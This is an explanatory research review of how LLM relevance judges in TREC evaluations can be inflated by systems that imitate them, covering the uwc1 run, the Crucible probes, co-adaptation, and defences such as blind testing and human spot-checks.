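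In an invented example, one query has four passages, A, B, C and D. People grade them 0, 2, 0 and 3, while the judge grades them 1, 2, 3 and 3. The judge therefore overrates A by one point and C by three.

| Order of the passages | nDCG from human grades | nDCG from the judge's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Original order: A, B, C, D | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Sorted by the judge's grades: C, D, B, A | 0.68 | 1.00 |
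| Sorted by the human grades: D, B, A, C | 1.00 | 0.96 |

A system that sorts results by the judge's grades improves them a little and gets the judge's maximum score of 1.00. Another system that puts the results in the order people want would score only 0.96, so a researcher who relied on the judge would reject the better system.

The judge is still useful below the maximum score, since it correctly scores both new orders above the original. Soboroff's prediction that every new and better model will score below the older one is therefore too strong. The theorem only rules out scores above the maximum, so a system that starts well below it can improve a great deal and get credit. The prediction is plausible when a better system competes with one that closely imitates the judge.

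In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues published an experiment in which they labelled documents from TREC pools as relevant at random and scored the systems with those labels. The best systems scored about as badly as the worst. Aslam and Savell later explained that the random labels rewarded systems for returning the same documents as other systems. Very good and very bad systems both return documents that few others find, so both got low scores. With an LLM judge, systems get credit for resembling the judge rather than each other.

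Human answer keys also have a ceiling, as Soboroff accepts. If organisers scored a second assessor as though she were a search system, she would lose points wherever she disagreed with the first. The ceiling alone is therefore no reason to prefer human grades, but there are two others. Search systems are supposed to serve people, so a system that matches human grades has at least matched the right target. And as Dietz points out, builders can't build a human assessor into their systems as a reusable component.

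### A run built to exploit the judge

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz describe trying the exploit in a live evaluation. Clarke's team designed a run called uwc1 to get a higher score from an automatic judge than it deserved, and entered it in the TREC 2024 RAG Track. UMBRELA's ranking of runs in that track had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking.

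The team pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs, which came from a mixture of older and neural search methods. GPT-4o graded these passages using a prompt from *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, then compared the highest-graded ones in pairs. The final order depended mainly on these comparisons, with ties broken first by grade and then by combined position in the preliminary runs.

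uwc1 ranked 5th under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under human grades. The team had used the same underlying model as the official judge but a different prompt, so approximating the judge was enough to raise the system's rank.

Clarke and Dietz set out to produce this result before anyone had graded the run, which makes it more convincing than an outlier noticed afterwards. But it is still only one run, human assessors graded 27 queries, and the published results had no error bars. The paper reports the mismatch in rank positions rather than points of nDCG, and where many systems have similar scores, a small difference in score can move a run many positions. Clarke and Dietz also didn't compare uwc1 with an otherwise identical run without the LLM steps, so the experiment can't show which part of the design caused the mismatch.

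### Agreement among the best systems

Clarke and Dietz also checked how much the tau of 0.89 depended on the weakest systems, which any judge can tell from strong ones. They ranked the 75 systems by human grades and recalculated tau on smaller groups from the top of the list. Then they simulated what would have happened if every participant had used UMBRELA as a re-ranker. They sorted each run's passages by the UMBRELA grades that the organisers had used for scoring, keeping the original order for ties. They scored the new runs with the human grades and with the same UMBRELA grades.

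| Systems compared | Pairs | Tau, runs as submitted | Tau, runs re-ranked by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 1,770 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 190 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 105 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | 45 | Not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | 10 | Not reported | -0.40 |

(The paper gives 0.85 instead of 0.84 in one place.) For the runs as submitted, a tau of 0.51 means that human and machine grades put roughly 47 of the 190 pairs among the top 20 in opposite orders. UMBRELA's top system ranks fifth by human grades, and the top system by human grades ranks sixth by UMBRELA's.

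Some of this drop would happen with any grader, because the best systems have similar scores. Two independent sets of human grades would also agree less about the top 20 systems than about all 75, but Clarke and Dietz don't estimate how much less. They acknowledge that some of the differences could be statistical noise. They conclude that the evidence is too weak to justify replacing human graders, which is easier to defend than claiming that the judge has failed. Weaker agreement about the top systems matters because researchers who reuse a test collection are usually trying to show that their system beats the best existing ones.

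Re-ranking lowered tau most clearly across the top 60, where the share of reversed pairs rose from 8% to 18%. It lowered tau by only 0.07 in both the top 20 and the top 15, so most of the disagreement there existed before any system in the simulation used the judge.

The figure of -0.40 for the top five systems is weak evidence that the judge prefers the worse ones. Five systems make ten pairs, and the judge reversed seven of them. A judge that ordered the five at random would reverse seven or more pairs about 24% of the time, so the result is consistent with a judge that can't tell the best five apart.

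The simulation reduced real differences between systems as well as the judge's ability to measure them. After re-ranking, all the systems order their passages by the same grades and differ mainly in which passages they found. Twelve of them scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human grades, and 27 queries may be too few to separate systems within a range of 0.04. For example, if the difference between two systems varied from query to query with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of their average difference would be about 0.03. The paper doesn't report a test that re-ranks all the runs with a different judge and then scores them with UMBRELA. Such a test would show how much of the drop in tau comes from circularity and how much from the systems becoming more alike.

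The values of the twelve scores are more informative than their order. A score above 0.95 under the judge's grades suggests almost no room for improvement, while a score of about 0.70 under human grades suggests plenty. Circularity may not explain the whole gap, because machine grades can produce a higher nDCG even for systems that don't use the judge. But re-ranking by the judge's own grades pushes the machine score towards its limit, after which ordering the passages better can't raise it.

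The scores stayed below 1.00 because nDCG compares each run with the best ordering of all the graded passages, including those the system never found. Once every system ranks with the judge, the judge's score mostly measures how many highly graded passages each system retrieved. Clarke and Dietz point out that a participant could in principle get a perfect score by pooling the results of many search methods and grading them all.

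The simulation may be close to a worst case for overall agreement, since every system used exactly the grades that later scored it. But all the systems shared the resulting inflation, and a mixed field, where only some systems re-rank with the judge, is less fair. Those systems gain on competitors that don't, which is the kind of differential error that reverses comparisons. The simulation didn't cover a mixed field, but uwc1 competed in one in the actual track.

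### How a real improvement can get an invalid score

Defenders of LLM judges can fairly object that re-ranking with a judge also makes the results better for people, and the critics' own evidence supports this.

Clarke's team entered another run, uwc2, by re-ranking the track's baseline run with an LLM and a grading prompt from earlier work by Arabzadeh and Clarke. Re-ranking moved the run from 9th to 4th by human grades and from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's grades. Clarke and Dietz report that, in the simulation, re-ranking with UMBRELA consistently improved the systems' scores under human grades. Dietz later described the same result more cautiously, as an improvement for several systems. She also cites a human-graded improvement from a judge that grades by several criteria, and notes that two open re-rankers, RankVicuna and RankZephyr, work on the same principle as an LLM judge. She calls the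 gains genuine, not a product of circular evaluation.

Re-ranking with a judge's grades can improve the results without justifying the higher scores the judge then gives them, because a re-ranker and a measure have to meet different standards. A re-ranker helps if its grades produce a better order than the one they replace, which an LLM can easily do when the old order came from counting words. To measure systems, the judge has to be right about the differences between them, even when some already use the best available re-ranker.

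The judge also gives the system credit for passages that the judge overrates, as it does with a ranker trained on machine grades. In the example with four passages, the new order is worth 0.08 by people's grades and 0.20 by the judge's. Ranking with a mostly correct judge can improve a system a lot, but if the same judge then grades the system, it may get a perfect score, and that score can't show whether the system assesses relevance better than the judge does.

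So the improvement is real, but its size can be measured only with human grades. Clarke and Dietz suggest that a judge that closely imitates human grades may be a strong ranking method rather than a valid way to evaluate one. On that view, it makes sense to build a good judge into the system and require new systems to beat it under human grades.

The two runs also show that using an LLM this way doesn't always produce a large mismatch. The ranks from people and UMBRELA differed by at most one position for uwc2, but by 23 for uwc1. The runs differed in their candidates, their prompts and whether they compared passages in pairs, and no experiment has separated these effects. A rule against LLM re-rankers would exclude runs like uwc2, whose better results people also recognized.

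### Whether judges favour systems built on language models

In the strictest form of circularity, a system ranks with the same judge that scores it. A weaker form could arise if LLMs tend to agree with each other about relevance. Any system that ranks with an LLM would then have an advantage, even if its builders knew nothing about the judge.

Balog, Metzler and Qin of Google DeepMind tested this in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*. For the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, they took BM25's top 100 passages for each query and reordered them. Seven of the new rankings came from LLM re-rankers built on T5, FLAN models or Gemini 1.5 Flash. Another six were "oracle" rankings made from the human grades, one perfect and five with deliberate errors, such as swapping the first passage with the last. Gemini models then graded the passages with the UMBRELA prompt. The results below are for Gemini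 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model.

| Ranking | 2019, human grades | 2019, Gemini | 2020, human grades | 2020, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 | 0.483 | 0.719 |
| RankT5 re-ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.696 | 0.899 |
| FLAN-UL2, comparing pairs | 0.734 | 0.928 | 0.718 | 0.917 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 | 0.699 | 0.933 |
| Oracle, first and last swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | 0.764 | 0.776 |
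| Oracle, perfect order | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.824 |

The perfect oracle is far ahead of every LLM re-ranker by human grades but behind all of them by Gemini's. Even by human grades, it scores less than 1.00 because it can only reorder what BM25 found. The three researchers call this a "clear and substantial bias" in favour of LLM-based rankers and describe their result as the first direct evidence of the effect.

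The evidence is weaker than that phrase implies, because the oracle is the human answer key turned into a run. By Soboroff's theorem, no other run using the same 100 passages can beat it under human grades, so its first place is also circular. The reversal shows that Gemini agrees with the LLM re-rankers more than with the assessors. Mistakes that Gemini shares with the re-rankers would cause this, but so would mistakes by the assessors, one of whom gave the top grade to a passage about the Thai flag. The oracle also has no information for ordering passages that people graded the same. An LLM re-ranker does, which could help it if Gemini gives those passages different grades.

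The comparison with BM25, a real system that uses no language model, shows little sign of bias. In 2019, the best LLM re-ranker led BM25 by 0.241 under human grades and 0.235 under Gemini's. In 2020, the leads were 0.235 and 0.214. A general bias toward LLM-based rankers should have made the leads larger under Gemini's grades, but they were smaller in both years.

Overall agreement between the human and Gemini orders is also much higher without the oracles. With all 14 rankings, tau was 0.077 in 2019 and 0.143 in 2020. For just BM25 and the seven re-rankers, tau calculated from the published scores is 0.86 in 2019 and 0.79 in 2020. Of the 42 pairs that Gemini reversed in 2019, 37 consisted of an oracle and an LLM re-ranker.

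A more troubling result comes from two re-rankers that used the same pairwise method with different models. In both years, Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades showed the Gemini-based re-ranker to be significantly better than the one based on FLAN-UL2. Human grades showed no significant difference in either year, and in 2020 they put the Gemini re-ranker slightly behind. A judge that favored its own model family would produce this pattern, though this is only one pair of systems. In another comparison, human grades separated RankT5 from a re-ranker based on FLAN-T5-XXL by 0.058 in 2019 (p < 0.001), but Gemini's grades showed no significant difference.

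Any such preference seems to be for the passages an LLM picks, since the same researchers found none for text an LLM had rewritten. They also looked for a combined effect by having RankT5 score the original and rewritten passages before Gemini graded them. Rewriting barely changed most of RankT5's scores, and the few that changed more rose about as often as they fell.

### Re-rankers put to work as judges

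If ranking and grading are the same prediction, an ordinary re-ranker should make a decent judge. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo et al., 2026) tested this on all five Deep Learning tracks with eight open re-rankers: three from the monoT5 family, two from RankLLaMA, and three versions of Rank1, which outputs its reasoning before its decision. All eight had been trained to rank on MS MARCO, with no further training as judges.

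The researchers converted the re-rankers' output into binary grades in two ways. The direct method used the "true" or "false" answers that MonoT5 and Rank1 give for each passage. The other method counted a passage as relevant if its score exceeded a cut-off, which the researchers chose using a different year's data. They used UMBRELA with GPT-4o for comparison. Some results for the direct method follow, with tau calculated from mean average precision.

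| Judge | Kappa, 2019 | Kappa, 2022 | Tau, 2019 | Tau, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA (GPT-4o) | 0.499 | 0.421 | 0.946 | 0.905 |
| monoT5, 220 million parameters | 0.389 | 0.239 | 0.883 | 0.810 |
| monoT5, 3 billion | 0.386 | 0.279 | 0.895 | 0.879 |
| Rank1, 7 billion | 0.429 | 0.425 | 0.901 | 0.922 |
| Rank1, 32 billion | 0.452 | 0.420 | 0.916 | 0.927 |

Meng and colleagues report that the re-rankers can outperform UMBRELA in about 40% to 50% of cases. They seem to count a case as a win whenever at least one re-ranker matched or beat UMBRELA. If each re-ranker is counted separately, the direct method matched or beat UMBRELA in 3 of 30 comparisons on kappa and 11 of 60 on tau. UMBRELA was usually the better judge, though Rank1 came close and was sometimes better. The results still support Soboroff's premise reasonably well, since these models were trained only to rank.

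Rank1 fits the premise less well. It was the best judge of the three families but, by human grades, the worst re-ranker. On the 2019 track, its three versions had a mean average precision of 0.40 to 0.42, compared with 0.43 to 0.46 for the others. Meng and colleagues suspect that the human grades underestimate it, because assessors had never seen 15% to 19% of the passages in its top tens, and ungraded passages count as non-relevant. If those passages are relevant, Rank1 is an example of Soboroff's ceiling with human grades as the answer key. But nobody has graded them, so Rank1 may simply be a weaker re-ranker.

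To look for bias, the researchers had the eight re-rankers judge nine runs: BM25 alone, and each re-ranker's reordering of BM25's top 1,000 passages. Each judge tended to score its own run highest and runs from its own family next. The RankLLaMA judges with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters each put their own run first and the other's second.

Much of a judge's preference for its own run arises because the same score both ranks and labels the passages. If the judge labels every passage above a certain score as relevant, a run sorted by that score will have all the "relevant" passages at the top, and no other order of those passages can do better. This would happen with any judge that labelled the full list, even one with no favouritism.

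Arithmetic doesn't explain why judges prefer some other models over others. MonoT5 and RankLLaMA judges rated their own families first and each other's second, and placed Rank1 much lower, sometimes close to plain BM25. They also tended to overestimate BM25, whereas UMBRELA and Rank1 judged it accurately. A builder could therefore gain an unintended advantage by choosing a re-ranker from the judge's family or from a family the judge favours. All eight re-rankers are far behind the language models of 2026, and the effect may be larger or smaller for current judges. Meng and colleagues also cite work by Fröbe and colleagues in which judges modelled on UMBRELA favoured LLM-based search systems, so the pattern isn't limited to re-rankers acting as judges.

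### A judge with information the systems lack

Soboroff allows one exception to his rule against machine-made answer keys. An LLM can supply the key if it has information about relevance that the systems it measures lack, for example because organisers have trained it on human grades for the same queries. Participants who don't have those grades can't reproduce the judge, so they can't sort documents by its grades. Büttcher and colleagues did something similar in 2007, when they trained a classifier on an incomplete set of human grades and used it to label more documents.

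This gives the judge the information advantage that *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* had mentioned as a possible answer to circularity. But organisers need human grades for every new set of queries, and the approach may stop working. Soboroff warns that a later model could outperform the specially trained judge, or could have learned the TREC grades from its own training data.

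### Replies to the critics

UMBRELA's developers don't appear to have published a direct reply to Clarke and Dietz, who had discussed their concerns with some of the developers and received early access to the data. In the abstract of the version they posted in January 2026, Clarke and Dietz still call the claim that LLM grades can fully replace human ones bold, and they cite the same TREC 2024 study.

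The two camps overlap. Soboroff co-authored the study by Upadhyay and colleagues that Clarke and Dietz criticise, and it came out about two months after he told readers in his own paper not to use LLMs for relevance judgments. Clarke and Dietz largely reproduced the study's result, but they note that few of the submitted runs used methods taken from LLM judges. They predict that agreement with human grades will fall as more builders add such methods to their systems. The 2024 runs can't show whether they are right.

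## What a system gains from knowing the test

A relevance judge is easy to copy because it applies one prompt to one passage at a time. RAG systems also write answers, and grading an answer requires several criteria, more than one prompt and a list of facts it should contain. Builders therefore have more to learn about the test and more ways to use that knowledge to raise their scores.

### How nugget grading works

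A nugget is a fact, or a question with its accepted answers, that a good response should cover. Nugget evaluation comes from TREC's 2003 question-answering track, according to *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024). Assessors traditionally wrote the nuggets and looked for them in each answer by hand. The 2024 paper introduced AutoNuggetizer, in which LLMs do both jobs.

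Walden, Weller and colleagues (2025) automated a related framework called ARGUE, which grades long answers with citations. Their program, Auto-ARGUE, goes through an answer sentence by sentence. One LLM prompt checks whether the sentence covers a nugget, and another checks whether the cited document supports the sentence. These decisions produce four measures:

- Nugget recall = nuggets covered / nuggets in the answer key
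- Nugget density = nuggets covered / sentences
- Relevant sentences = sentences that cover a nugget / all sentences
- Citation support = citations that support their sentence / all citations

Suppose the answer key for a request about boiling eggs has four nuggets, and a system writes five sentences with one citation each. Two of the sentences together cover three nuggets, and four of the citations support their sentences. Recall is 0.75, density is 0.60, the share of relevant sentences is 0.40 and citation support is 0.80. The system then deletes the three sentences that cover no nuggets, one of which had the bad citation. The share of relevant sentences and citation support both rise to 1.00, and recall stays at 0.75. The answer contains no new facts, though a reader may prefer it for being shorter.

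### The Crucible experiments

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what builders gain from knowing the criteria, the judge's prompts and the answer key. Its test collection, the 2024 pilot of the TREC track NeuCLIR, has 19 requests and ten million news documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. For each request, assessors read the relevant documents in the original language and wrote an answer key of 10 to 20 nuggets on average, without help from an LLM. If an LLM had written the key, a system could have reproduced much of it without seeing it, so giving the system the key would have changed little.

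The tested system, Crucible, is modeled on the grading method. It writes its own nuggets from retrieved documents, extracts sentences that answer them, and assembles the sentences into an answer with citations. Both Crucible and the judge, Auto-ARGUE, used Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model.

| What the builder knows | How the experiment simulated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria | Compare Crucible with a system built for another track's grading | Crucible scores 16% to 100% higher, depending on the measure |
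| The judge's prompts | Discard sentences that fail Auto-ARGUE's own citation check | Citation support rises by 18% to 20% |
| The answer key | Replace Crucible's nuggets with the assessors' | Nugget recall rises by 44% to 59% |
| The prompts and the key | Do both | All four measures reach 0.97 to 0.99 |

The percentages are relative, so a 19% gain would take a score of 0.80 to about 0.95.

The result for the criteria is the hardest to interpret. The comparison system, GINGER, also builds answers from nuggets, but it retrieves documents and organises facts differently, so some of Crucible's lead may come from better engineering. Organisers also want systems to build towards published criteria, provided that the criteria cover what readers need.

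Knowing the prompts helped more clearly, but the gains were moderate on most measures. Citation support rose by 24% to 33% when Crucible also dropped sentences whose source passage didn't cover the intended nugget. Filters for nugget coverage raised the share of relevant sentences by only 3% to 7%, and usually lowered recall because they can only remove text. Dietz and colleagues call the evidence on prompts a weak signal.

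Crucible's scores of 0.97 to 0.99 follow almost directly from its design. It searches for the facts in the answer key, then keeps only the sentences that pass the judge's own prompts, run on the same model. This is the nugget-based version of sorting passages by the judge's grades.

### Whether the answers improved

Dietz and colleagues don't regard these scores as real achievements, but no one systematically graded the answers by hand, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain was real. The team read two answers to one request about lawsuits over Bayer's weedkiller Roundup, one from the basic version of Crucible and one from the version that knew both the prompts and the key. They disagreed about which had more relevant facts. The basic answer gave more figures on court cases and settlements. The other identified the parties more clearly, and one team member considered its citations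 more faithful.

An answer that covers every nugget an assessor wrote may well be better for that assessor. But the inflated score misleads people about how well the system will handle the next request, for which it won't have the nuggets.

Outside an experiment, a system would have to guess the key. Crucible did guess one of the Roundup nuggets, a question about how much the court ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) provides a small check. For a request about the Murchison meteorite, it pairs ten human-written nuggets with nuggets generated by its own software, mainly using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only two pairs clearly matched, though the other eight covered related points. Perfect knowledge of the key therefore looks like an upper limit, at least for models from 2024. A partial guess can still help, because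 a sentence written to answer one question often answers a related one.

### Early results from TREC 2025

The same team entered Crucible in several TREC 2025 tracks. Better nuggets raised its recall in RAGTIME from 0.27 to 0.33. In DRAGUN, a track on helping readers judge whether news is trustworthy, the coverage filter raised the support score from 0.166 to 0.173, but the increase was not statistically significant.

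The citation filter had a much larger effect. In RAGTIME, where Auto-ARGUE checks the citations, the filter raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the different methods there all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG Track, where people checked the citations, different methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. Dietz and colleagues conclude that their attack exposed a weakness in the judge's prompt.

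That conclusion is plausible but unproven, because the automatic and manual figures come from different tracks. RAGTIME's documents are news stories in four languages, while the RAG Track uses the MS MARCO web collection, and the two tracks calculate citation scores differently. The paper also doesn't report which version of Crucible earned which human score, so the filter may have raised the human scores too. A direct test would have people check the citations in the RAGTIME answers.

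The team disclosed its method in the description of a Crucible run, which NIST lists in the TREC proceedings. The run kept a sentence only if its citation and nugget coverage passed Auto-ARGUE's checks.

The filter did not win the track either. TREC's published RAGTIME scores have no column headings, but they appear to be a combined score, sentence support and nugget coverage. Nine of the ten Crucible runs have support between 0.92 and 0.97, yet the best of them ranks only 15th of 61 on the combined score because it covers about 43% of the nuggets. Another team's run, pybm25, has support of 0.97 but covers less than 1% of the nuggets, which puts it near the bottom. Inflating support alone helps less when the score also includes coverage, at least until builders can guess the nuggets.

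### Probing a judge before builders adopt it

Crucible's filters are a subversion probe, a deliberate change to a system made to test whether the judge's scores can be inflated. A researcher can add the same filters to any existing system and have both the judge and people score its answers before and after the change. If both scores rise, the change is worth keeping. If only the judge's score rises, the researcher has found a weakness in the judge and can run the probe again to see whether a proposed safeguard fixes it.

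Probes also help when suitable test systems are scarce. A judge checked only against older systems may fail on newer ones that borrow from LLM judges. Applying a probe to many old systems simulates these newer ones before they appear, as Clarke and Dietz did by re-ranking the TREC 2024 runs with UMBRELA. Their simulation included human grades for the modified runs, which the NeuCLIR experiment with Crucible lacked. The NeuCLIR experiment therefore shows that scores can rise, but not how far they differ from human grades.

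### The co-adaptation claim

Dietz argues that this change will happen across the field, in what she calls a co-adaptation spiral. Each stage leads to the next, but there is less evidence for the later stages.

| Stage | Status |
|---|---|
| People validate a judge on existing systems | Established for several judges |
| Builders put the judge into their systems because it improves results | Evidence of improvement; little evidence of how far the practice has spread |
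| The judge agrees less with people about the new systems | Evidence from simulations and a few runs; prediction for the field as a whole |
| Worse systems win, and researchers and companies adopt them | Prediction |
| The scores still look healthy, so more builders copy the judge | Prediction |

Automatic judges have been validated, but on past systems. Walden and colleagues found good agreement between Auto-ARGUE and people on the systems entered in NeuCLIR in 2024. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared an LLM with people on citations from 45 systems and found a tau of about 0.8. In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), the organisers of DRAGUN go further and write that their automatic judge can score future systems consistently with the human-graded leaderboard, which is the assumption Dietz disputes.

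The clearest count of adoption comes from RAGTIME, where ten of the 59 valid runs were Crucible runs. All ten came from the team that built Crucible to expose the problem. The practice is probably more common than that, since re-ranking with an LLM is an established technique, but the count isn't evidence of a field-wide shift.

In the 2025 RAG Track, a year after the runs that Clarke and Dietz analysed, Upadhyay and colleagues still found the automatic grades reliable for comparing retrieval runs, which is some evidence against a rapid decline. The result is compatible with a slower decline, or with one limited to the best systems.

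Dietz also predicts that an LLM judge will be unable to tell the best systems apart once they satisfy everything it checks, because it can only reward qualities it can detect. This would happen even if nobody copied the judge. She proposes testing the prediction on strong systems improved with LLM judges.

### Safeguards that builders can copy

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a web article that makes the same argument, rejects most technical defences because builders can put anything in their system that organisers can put in the judge. Builders can train against an ensemble of judges. Varying the prompt changes its wording but not the underlying signal, and judges from different companies have learned from much of the same text. Like Dietz, the article recommends fresh human checks in every cycle.

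The argument is strong for any method that organisers publish, since a builder can run the same code. It is weaker for information that builders have never seen, because they can copy the practice of using hidden nuggets but can only guess the nuggets themselves. The article lists hidden labels among the defences that fail, yet it also recommends human-written nuggets that an LLM can't regenerate from the query. These positions are consistent only if the "hidden" labels are ones that a model could predict.

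Keeping the prompts secret offers less protection. Clarke's uwc1 run ranked much higher when judged by UMBRELA than by people, even though the run used a different prompt from UMBRELA's. A secret prompt stops builders from checking each sentence against the judge's exact decision, as Crucible did, but they can easily infer the general criteria.

Ensembles may still make an attack harder and reduce errors specific to one model. The Crucible experiments used a single judge, so it is still unknown how much ensembles help against a builder who knows about them. Testing Crucible's filters against an ensemble would be a natural next experiment.

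### A judge from another model family

The best evidence for a technical defence comes from DoGMaTiQ, the software that generated the meteorite nuggets. It summarises each retrieved document, writes one to six question-answer pairs from the summary, and merges questions that mean the same thing. A classifier then scores the nuggets on 19 criteria, such as clarity and fit with the request, and the top 20 become the answer key. Each answer stays linked to its source document, a property called document grounding.

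Li and colleagues used these nuggets to rank the 59 RAGTIME runs on 16 requests, once with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing them and once with Llama. They compared both rankings with rankings based on nuggets written by people.

| Model that wrote the nuggets | Tau when Auto-ARGUE matched the human nuggets to answers | Tau when people matched them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.734 | 0.505 |
| Llama | 0.319 | 0.505 |

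The ten Crucible runs, which used Llama, stood out with inflated scores when the evaluation used Llama nuggets, but not when it used Claude nuggets. Li and colleagues conclude that combining document grounding with a different model family defends against this kind of circularity.

The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. Both sets of nuggets were grounded in documents, so grounding can't explain the difference. Claude may also have written better nuggets, since Li and colleagues found the Llama ones less tailored to the person making the request. When the comparison was limited to one top-priority run per team, and so to at most one Crucible run, tau for the Llama nuggets rose from 0.319 to 0.485. That rise fits the circularity explanation, but 0.485 is still well below Claude's 0.748 on the same subset.

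The right-hand column is more damaging because, when people did the matching, the two sets of nuggets agreed equally well with the human ranking. Claude's nuggets remained better only on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top systems (0.383 against 0.287). They have a large advantage only in the left-hand column, where the reference ranking comes from Auto-ARGUE, a Llama-based judge whose checks some of the Crucible runs had used as filters.

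Li and colleagues also expect that a version of Crucible running on Claude would get inflated scores from the Claude nuggets. Using a different model family therefore protects an evaluation only while builders don't know which family it is or don't switch to it.

### Blind testing through TIRA and TREC Auto-Judge

Dietz and colleagues recommend sharing test collections through platforms that keep the answer key hidden. On one such platform, TIRA, participants submit software instead of results. The organisers run the software on data that participants can't see, and can rerun it later on new requests or altered documents.

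TREC Auto-Judge uses TIRA to compare judges. After participants in other TREC tracks submit their answers, the Auto-Judge organisers remove the teams' names and give the answers to judge developers, who must rank the systems before the human assessments come out. No judge can therefore have learned the official grades in training, although a model may still have seen the topics. This process also tests judges on current systems, which addresses Dietz's complaint about old ones.

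*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) reports baseline results on answers from three TREC 2025 tracks. The LLM judges used Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, with the UMBRELA prompt for two tracks and a prompt about news credibility for the third, DRAGUN. For comparison, a simple formula scored each answer without an LLM, using its BM25 score, its word overlap with the query and its length.

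| Tau with the official ranking | No LLM | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGUN | 0.531 | 0.395 | 0.432 |
| RAG | 0.264 | 0.486 | 0.507 |
| RAGTIME, combined score | 0.251 | 0.539 | 0.473 |
| RAGTIME, nugget coverage | 0.382 | 0.691 | 0.673 |

Ignoring ties, the LLM judges put 15% to 30% of system pairs in the wrong order. On DRAGUN, the formula ranked the systems better overall than either LLM, though both LLMs did better on a measure that emphasises the top of the ranking. These results are much weaker than UMBRELA's tau of 0.89 in the TREC 2024 study, but the drop is not evidence of co-adaptation, because that study graded passages and a prompt designed for passages may suit long answers poorly.

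The RAGTIME figures also need careful reading, because Auto-ARGUE produced the official scores using Llama 3.3 70B. Farzi and colleagues suggest that this may be why the Llama judge beat the Qwen judge there. But when they ran Auto-ARGUE's own citation prompt on Llama 3.1, a model from the same family, the resulting ranking had a tau of only 0.465 with the official one for sentence support. They attribute the difference to the model version and to how they combined the decisions. A builder who knows the prompt but not the exact model may therefore reproduce the judge only roughly.

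Auto-Judge became an official track in 2026, according to TREC's *Call for Participation*. According to the TREC Auto-Judge website, submissions are due on 14 October 2026 and will be compared with human assessments after the TREC conference, so the 2026 judges have no official results yet. *TREC Auto-Judge*, the track proposal by Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, schedules adversarial tests for the second year.

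The proposal also includes a public archive of judges and encourages researchers to use the winning judge in the next cycle whenever human assessment isn't possible. That would help them choose a good judge, but every builder would also know which judge to copy.

If the nuggets are secret, researchers can't find mistakes in them or work out why a system lost points, and they depend on the organisers to keep the platform running. The Crucible experiments were possible only because Auto-ARGUE's code and the NeuCLIR nuggets were available. As a compromise, Auto-Judge delays the release of its official rankings and grades but gives participants their scores online. Organisers could similarly keep nuggets secret while teams build their systems, then release them for others to inspect. Once the nuggets are public, a high score from a later system is much harder to trust, so organisers need new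 requests and new nuggets for the next round.

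## Human spot-checks and planted control items

Even when builders know the judge and the answer key, organisers can test a high score by having people regrade some of the system's results. The usual human check measures average agreement between the judge and people. *Cultural Analytics for Good* (2026), for example, used GPT-5 mini to grade results from 19th-century British writings for 35 queries, with at least 100 documents per query. Experts checked a random 40% of the grades, or at least about 1,400, and found high consistency. A sample that large would contain almost any common error, but a single consistency figure can't show whether the errors favour one system.

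### What to record

People who check an LLM judge should grade each document before they see its grade. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled speakers' attributes in several languages, annotators made their own decisions before seeing the model's output. An expert later reviewed the disagreements and looked for errors that the model kept making. Deciding first kept the annotators' decisions independent, and they could still learn from the model, which sometimes found examples they had overlooked.

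Checkers should also write down why the grades differ, because counts of disagreements don't show how to fix them. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025), a judge that scored several criteria was at least two grades away from the human grade on 1,009 of 4,412 documents, and it was too lenient in 92% of those cases. On closer inspection, documents that people graded 0 and the judge graded 2 seemed to be on topic but missing important details of the query. Clearer instructions might correct those grades but would do little about planted text.

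An LLM judge and a human checker may give a document the same grade for different reasons. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) asked models to mark the useful parts of relevant documents and found that their choices often didn't match people's. A judge that bases the right grade on the wrong sentence may fail on the next document, so it helps if checkers mark the sentence that decided their grade.

The last step is to break the disagreements down. Take the two invented systems from earlier, where A has a true precision of 0.60 and B has 0.50, and the judge passes 20% of A's non-relevant documents but 40% of B's. If people check 100 results from each, they should find roughly this:

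| Errors in 100 checked results | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-relevant documents graded relevant | 8 | 20 |
| Relevant documents graded non-relevant | 6 | 5 |
| All errors | 14 | 25 |

Overall agreement is 80.5%, but B has 20 false positives to A's 8. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance in only about one in 70 such checks.

Breaking B's false positives down by machine grade, length and shared query words may then reveal their cause. Each breakdown needs a comparison group. Relevant documents also contain many of the query's words, for example, so Alaofi and colleagues compared false positives with correctly accepted passages as well as correctly rejected ones. For length, checkers can compare the machine grades of long and short documents that people graded the same.

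A checker who tries 20 breakdowns should expect about one to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Any pattern found this way needs confirming on documents nobody has checked yet.

### How many checks it takes

If a share q of the documents is affected by some error, the chance that n random checks include at least one affected document is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

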